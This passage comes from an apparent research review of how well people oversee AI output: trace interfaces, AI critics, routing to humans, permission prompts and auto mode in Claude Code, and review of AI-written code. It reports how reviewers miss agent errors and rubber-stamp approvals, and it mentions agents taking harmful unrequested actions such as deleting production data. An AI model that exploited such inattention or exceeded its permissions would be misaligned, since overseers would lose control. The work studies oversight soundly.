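| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but people spent a third longer on it and looked at the full trace more often. Some found it hard to follow without the agent's steps. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the extra checking rather than from the list itself.

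The tasks also differed between designs. Each design had only two wrong answers, and nearly everyone judged both, so a single obvious mistake could explain the six-judgment difference between the specification and the flowchart.

### Why a sensible plan misled people

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

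An agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out one step badly. For the aquarium, the plan is to find the prices of passes and day tickets, multiply the ticket price by four visits, and compare the totals. The plan is right whether the agent read the youth price on the aquarium's website or guessed it. A flowchart of the plan looks much the same in both cases because it doesn't show where the price came from.

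A sensible plan is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and the plan looks sensible for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A sensible plan should then lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong only from 50% to 46%. A strange plan is more informative, since 80% of the answers that come with one would be wrong. Reviewers can reasonably look over the plan for reasons to reject an answer, but a sensible plan is a poor reason to approve one.

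A list of steps also omits what the agent failed to do. One participant ranked the specification highest because it was the only design that showed what the agent could not find.

### Faster checks, but just as many misses

The final study tested an interface that linked a specification to the relevant passages and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web.

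Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole improvement came from a drop in false rejections from two to zero.

When people found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the saving may be due to chance. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. The interval for that difference barely excludes zero.

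The ticks may explain the higher confidence. The researchers put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong, so a full column of ticks reflected only the agent's own assessment of its work.

An experiment would need roughly 1,700 judgments per interface to reliably detect a rise from 73% to 77%. The participants in all three studies worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so other users might do worse. In the final study, many people also repeated the task themselves in the browser, which could have hidden a difference between the interfaces. The studies are good evidence that capable people miss agents' errors and feel reassured by a sensible process, but weak evidence about which layout is best.

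### Critics that point out faults

Another way to help reviewers is to leave the output unchanged and have a second AI model, a *critic*, point out its faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic trained by OpenAI. The researchers paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT found substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

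CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. A longer list of problems is more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another contractor read the answer and the critique, and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The rate may have been higher with critiques because the critic picked out worse answers or because its critiques persuaded contractors to give lower ratings, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

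More recent AI critics find many planted errors, but they can all miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. For the seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which add up when several critics work together. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar test on 30 preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. Capable systems caught severe errors more often than mild ones, and most had false-alarm rates below 10% on clean copies. If five systems each independently raised a false alarm on 10% of clean papers, together they would flag 41% of them. Some critics raise false alarms far more often. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*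 (2026) reports that language models often rejected correct programs, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

### What false alarms do to a reviewer

A person has to check each alarm, so a critic can waste the attention it is meant to save. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI designed a later code reviewer with this in mind. They want its comments to make the following as large as possible:

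P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment has a benefit of 10 units, checking any comment subtracts 1 and a false alarm subtracts another 1. A comment is then worth showing if it has at least an 18% chance of being correct. If a false alarm subtracts 5, because engineers start to ignore the tool, the minimum rises to 40%. OpenAI chose to let the tool miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms.

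Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the code review tool's comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its own tool's findings as incorrect. An engineer may ignore a correct but trivial comment, or not bother to mark a wrong one, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic's tool is far more accurate.

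InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic adopted the tool. The tool finds an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50, so it finds fewer issues per line in large changes. Human reviewers also comment less on each file in a large change, although large changes may contain more routine code.

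None of these numbers measures how many faults get past both the tool and the engineer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. The rational inattention model predicts something similar even for reviewers who know exactly how good the critic is. In the earlier example with a 5% fault rate, 17 faults per 1,000 outputs get through unaided review. Suppose a critic catches 71% of faults and raises no false alarms. Only 1.5% of the outputs it passes are faulty, which is below the inattention threshold of 1.9%, so the reviewer approves them all unread and about 15 faults per 1,000 outputs still get through.

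### Where critics direct attention

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how being given a review changes where people look in code. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews of short programs containing planted problems. They worked alone, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a complete list of the problems, which the researchers presented as an AI's review.

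Developers who received either kind of review mostly looked at the places it mentioned. Those given ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised, but they found more minor problems and no more serious ones than developers who worked alone. This resembles the search example in which a list of likely faults leads the reviewer to skip the rest of an output they would otherwise have read. Even the complete list saved no time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They were also no more confident in their reviews, unlike the people who used Microsoft's new interface.

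Noticing an AI's mistake doesn't always lead people to correct their own judgment. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. They caught 51% of false positives and 40% of false negatives. Yet they revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right, so their revisions hardly depended on whether the AI had made a mistake.

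### Sending the uncertain cases to people

An organisation can also save attention by *routing*, or deciding case by case whether to use the AI's answer or a person's. The hope is for *complementarity*, where the combination does better than either alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences written by its Gemini model, each either accurate or inaccurate.

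The team's AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed with the most common one. The 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, about 15% of the total, went to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3%. Sending them to people therefore raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, although people were less accurate than the AI on the full set. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same data, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

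*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) are follow-up studies with overlapping teams. They tried routing on a wider range of tasks, including reasoning, long documents and spotting deception by an AI.

| Study | AI alone | People alone | With routing | With perfect routing |
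|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | on average, 0.3 points below the better of the two | 78.0% |

In the later studies, people could have corrected many of the AI's errors, but the routing rules seldom picked the right cases. On the deception tasks in Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Lei You's model of screening predicts little benefit from such a signal, because screening without information amounts to picking cases at random.

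### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind also tested whether raters did better when they could see the AI fact-checker's search results and selected quotations. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, raters were right 79.3% of the time with this evidence and 71.3% without it. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance, so the evidence did no measurable harm there. Combining routing with this help raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

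Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, raising the raters' accuracy to 86%. But when the AI was wrong, it made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the AI's arguments for each verdict avoided that harm but didn't help when the AI was right.

Quotations make a sentence easier to check because raters don't have to find the source themselves, while a verdict lets them skip the check. But the benefit of quotations depended on the raters' skill. When the team repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, now more practised, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the uncertain cases, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate.

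Showing several possible answers doesn't seem to prevent overreliance. Xu and colleagues gave people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's preferred answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People tended to fix on the suggestion they read first.

Shi and colleagues randomised the order of three suggested answers, but on questions the AI got wrong, people were right 20.6% of the time with the suggestions and 36.7% without help. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The result matters for safety because people with suggestions were also worse at recognising detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent. They caught 81.2% of these plans, compared with 89.7% without help, so they missed about 19%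 rather than 10%.

Both teams also had an AI split each task into smaller questions and pass the uncertain ones to people. This helped Xu and colleagues' participants with long documents and fact-finding, but not with deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving deceptively, the system generated questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was deceiving anyone. A reviewer can answer every question correctly and still miss a fault that none of them covers.

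### Questioning the model directly

In *open consultancy*, people discuss a question with a model that argues for the answer it picked as correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies to test whether more structured help works better. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

In one study, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions. They could all talk freely to a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right on its own, but half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments gave no overall advantage, although it improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

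If overall accuracy really was unchanged, a gain of 3 percentage points on the wrong answers must have come with a loss of 1 point on the right ones, which were three times as common. That would still be worthwhile for an organisation if accepting a wrong answer does it far more harm than rejecting a right one.

In the other study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. Half also received step-by-step guidance from the model on checking its claims. Again, the guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even the wrong ones. Searching for a claim tends to turn up pages that mention it, and people may also give more weight to information that agrees with an answer they have already read.

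Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a model did better than people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Participants with access to the model may have done better by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers to everything else, rather than by catching its mistakes. That advantage shrinks as models learn the facts that people used to supply.

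### What a reviewer can safely skip

A layout reduces how much reviewers must read only if they have good reason to trust the parts they skip. Flowcharts and ticks made by the agent under review give little reason for trust, so they mostly make reviewers feel they have read enough. A critic's review with no comments has the same effect if reviewers don't know how many faults the critic misses. Verbatim quotations do reduce reading because reviewers no longer have to search for the source, although the AI still chooses what to quote. A list of assumptions reduces reading if most faults are in the listed assumptions.

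Computer-checked proofs in mathematics reduce the work of review much further. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the manuscripts (about 325) came with proof code that a computer can check.

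An author writes such a proof in the language Lean by stating the theorem, the definitions and the argument as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A sign error in the argument would normally make the check fail. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore skip the argument, however long it is, and read the statement and the definitions it uses.

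The definitions and theorem statements still need a careful reader, because Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the code means what the manuscript claims. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean. An author can also write a definition so strict that nothing satisfies it, and any theorem about such objects is then true only because there are none. Many people have already read the definitions in Lean's standard library, so new ones deserve the most attention. The reader should also check that the author hasn't added unproved assumptions, which Lean can list with one command.

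A similar check could confirm that the water report's recommendation follows from its inputs. The engineer could then skip the calculations and spend the ten minutes on the inputs, including the 0.4% growth rate, but would still have to know that the city's planners expect 1.4%.

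## Approvals and review in deployed AI agents

Programmers who use an AI coding agent often review its actions one at a time, while the task is still under way. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

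### Prompts and plans

A 97% approval rate could mean that users rejected exactly the 3% of requested actions that were unwanted, or that most users clicked "allow" without reading. Neither post reports how many of the approved actions should have been rejected, so the miss rate is unknown. The rejection rate fell from 7% to 3% between the two posts, possibly because the agent improved, users became less careful, or the mix of users and commands changed.

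The rejection rate limits the information the verdicts can carry to at most 0.19 bits per prompt when users reject 3%, and 0.96 bits per plan when they reject 39%.

Rational inattention can explain the contrast between plans and permission prompts. Users know what they want from the agent, so they can easily see whether a plan matches it, and mismatches are common. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work. Dangerous commands are rare, and working out what a command does takes effort. But habituation predicts the same contrast, because plans appear less often than permission prompts and look different.

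Some approval prompts give users little information about the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes the problem to users approving actions automatically in 80 cases, and to prompts that didn't show what the command would do in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Reading such a prompt more carefully wouldn't help unless the user also opened the script. People file these reports only after something has gone wrong, so the numbers don't show how common the problem is.

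Many users have stopped seeing some or all of the prompts, so the 97% covers only those that people still answer. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

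Anthropic infers that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible use of attention, since it saves the effort of answering routine prompts. But people who have turned prompts off can object only by interrupting, so they might interrupt more without watching any more closely. They may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks that need more guidance.

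Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

People were also less involved in harder work. Among actions that Anthropic's customers ran through its API, 87% of those in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares may be lower. The pattern makes sense if approving every step takes more effort as tasks get longer, but it means that people are least involved in the tasks where the agent may be most likely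 to make mistakes.

### One dangerous command

Usage records can't show what people miss, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers were told it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

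The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least helpful on the commands that the check missed.

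The experiment is weaker evidence about developers working on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so rejecting a dangerous command brought them little benefit, and rational inattention predicts that they would barely look at the prompts. A developer whose agent is about to delete a customer database has a much stronger reason to read the prompt.

Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, since the post announced that the automated check would become the default. The post doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the check rejected in the experiment. The gap between the check and the testers is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the testers were inattentive. In March, Anthropic wrote that the check was not a substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and the August post still advises users to review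 those changes themselves.

Some evidence comes from real work, where users had something to lose. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, and the comparison doesn't establish that the automated check was safer. Still, the 6.3% figure suggests that people approve harmful actions even when the damage is real.

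### Learning or habituation?

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have learned to expect safe prompts. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tester starts out believing that 5% of prompts are dangerous, as firmly as if they had already seen 20 prompts and one was dangerous. After 32 more safe prompts, the tester's estimate falls to 1 in 52, or 1.9%. That is low enough to reach the inattention threshold in the earlier worked example, so the tester stops looking.

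Habituation predicts a similar decline, but a break should reverse it, whereas a tester who had learned that prompts were safe would still believe it the next morning. Researchers could also remove the need for learning by telling testers in advance how many prompts were dangerous. Anthropic reports no such comparisons, so its experiment can't separate the two explanations. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is measured across different people. Unless the timing was random, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

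The decline explains few of the misses, whatever its cause. If testers had kept rejecting 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Even early in a session, they caught a smaller share than Turan's simulated reviewer catches when most tired. They may have formed a habit of approving prompts in their other work, thought little was at stake, or not understood the commands.

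People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these. Rational inattention predicts this higher rate when faults are common, but the prompts also described the actions in plain language, which made them easier to judge.

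Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. Another group first set rules to allow, ask about or never permit actions such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. If tiredness from answering prompts were the main problem, this group should have done better. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected. But the two designs differed in several ways, so the number of prompts may not explain the result.

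### How developers decide what to check

Developers mostly describe their own checking as a choice. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants said their permission decisions depended on how risky and wide-ranging an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. These factors correspond roughly to the model's fault rate, effort of checking and stakes. But people can give sensible reasons for what is really a habit, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

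Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. They put most of their effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards. One developer read and approved every line of code that other teams would depend on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

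When reviewing finished work, these developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had done the work well.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of the changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The reliance on plans may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many of them. Developers said that fixing a plan saves effort later, when changes are harder to make. But they may then check less of the work itself, and in Microsoft's study of agent traces, a sensible plan misled people.

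Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects also saves effort, because those are the hardest to check. One developer said of an unfamiliar code library, "I usually will have to trust the model." The model of a reviewer with limited attention predicts this trust, but the trust leaves developers least protected where they are least likely to notice a mistake by chance. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when these developers were giving agents fairly small tasks, so the interviews may offer little evidence about supervising an agent that works for hours.

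### Checks that couldn't reveal the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people using an agent to write short Python programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a *silent defect*, a mistake that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

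Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but much of it couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The 43 failures break down as follows.

| What happened | Defects |
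|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, people never produced the evidence they needed. Skill seems to matter as well as attention. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups are small.

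People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing it. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures. Low stakes may have contributed, as they may have in Anthropic's experiment. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check important work more carefully.

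After three tasks, participants learned how well their programs had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and if the feedback helped, it did so by showing participants where to look.

Visible failures may have a much shorter effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after the agent's code failed a test, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success should hardly change a sensible estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, so a brief increase in alertness explains this drop better than learning does. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, people did no better after a visible failure than before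 one.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Someone reviewing finished code can take longer than someone answering a permission prompt, but there is now much more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that in June 2025 set a goal of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. About 90% of the pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

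| | Before the rise in AI-written code | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a fixed amount of attention spread over more work. In the ball-counting experiments, people gave the task more attention when accuracy brought a higher reward, but these reviewers had more work and no clear increase in the reward for checking it. Together, the figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two thirds, and the number that no person reviewed about ninefold.

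Small, correct changes may need no comment, so an approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. *Pomona* (2026) describes an AI tool at Bloomberg that proposes small code improvements. Over three months, one team accepted 32 of the tool's 39 pull requests, 25 of them with no comment beyond the required review.

How long AI-written code spends in review varies by setting. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author, and drew 9% more comments. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests were typically merged faster than people's in every month studied, and that a smaller share received any review, although the gap was narrowing. In a separate set of projects on GitHub,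 a site where programmers share code, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. None of these figures measures reading time, and the time to merge includes waiting.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% said they required more evidence before approving it. If they still had doubts, 44% would withhold approval from AI-written code, compared with 19% for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also finds that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the changes had passed the automated tests.

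This caution may not carry over into decisions. Rahman, Alam and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. Telling them that AI had written a change made no detectable difference, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. That fits the prediction that people miss more when checking takes more effort.

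He and colleagues found no sudden rise in defects that got past review as human review declined. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers may have skipped mostly safe changes, or the AI reviews may have caught what people would have found. But these measures miss defects that nobody has discovered. Bug fixes per developer also rose an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The records don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.
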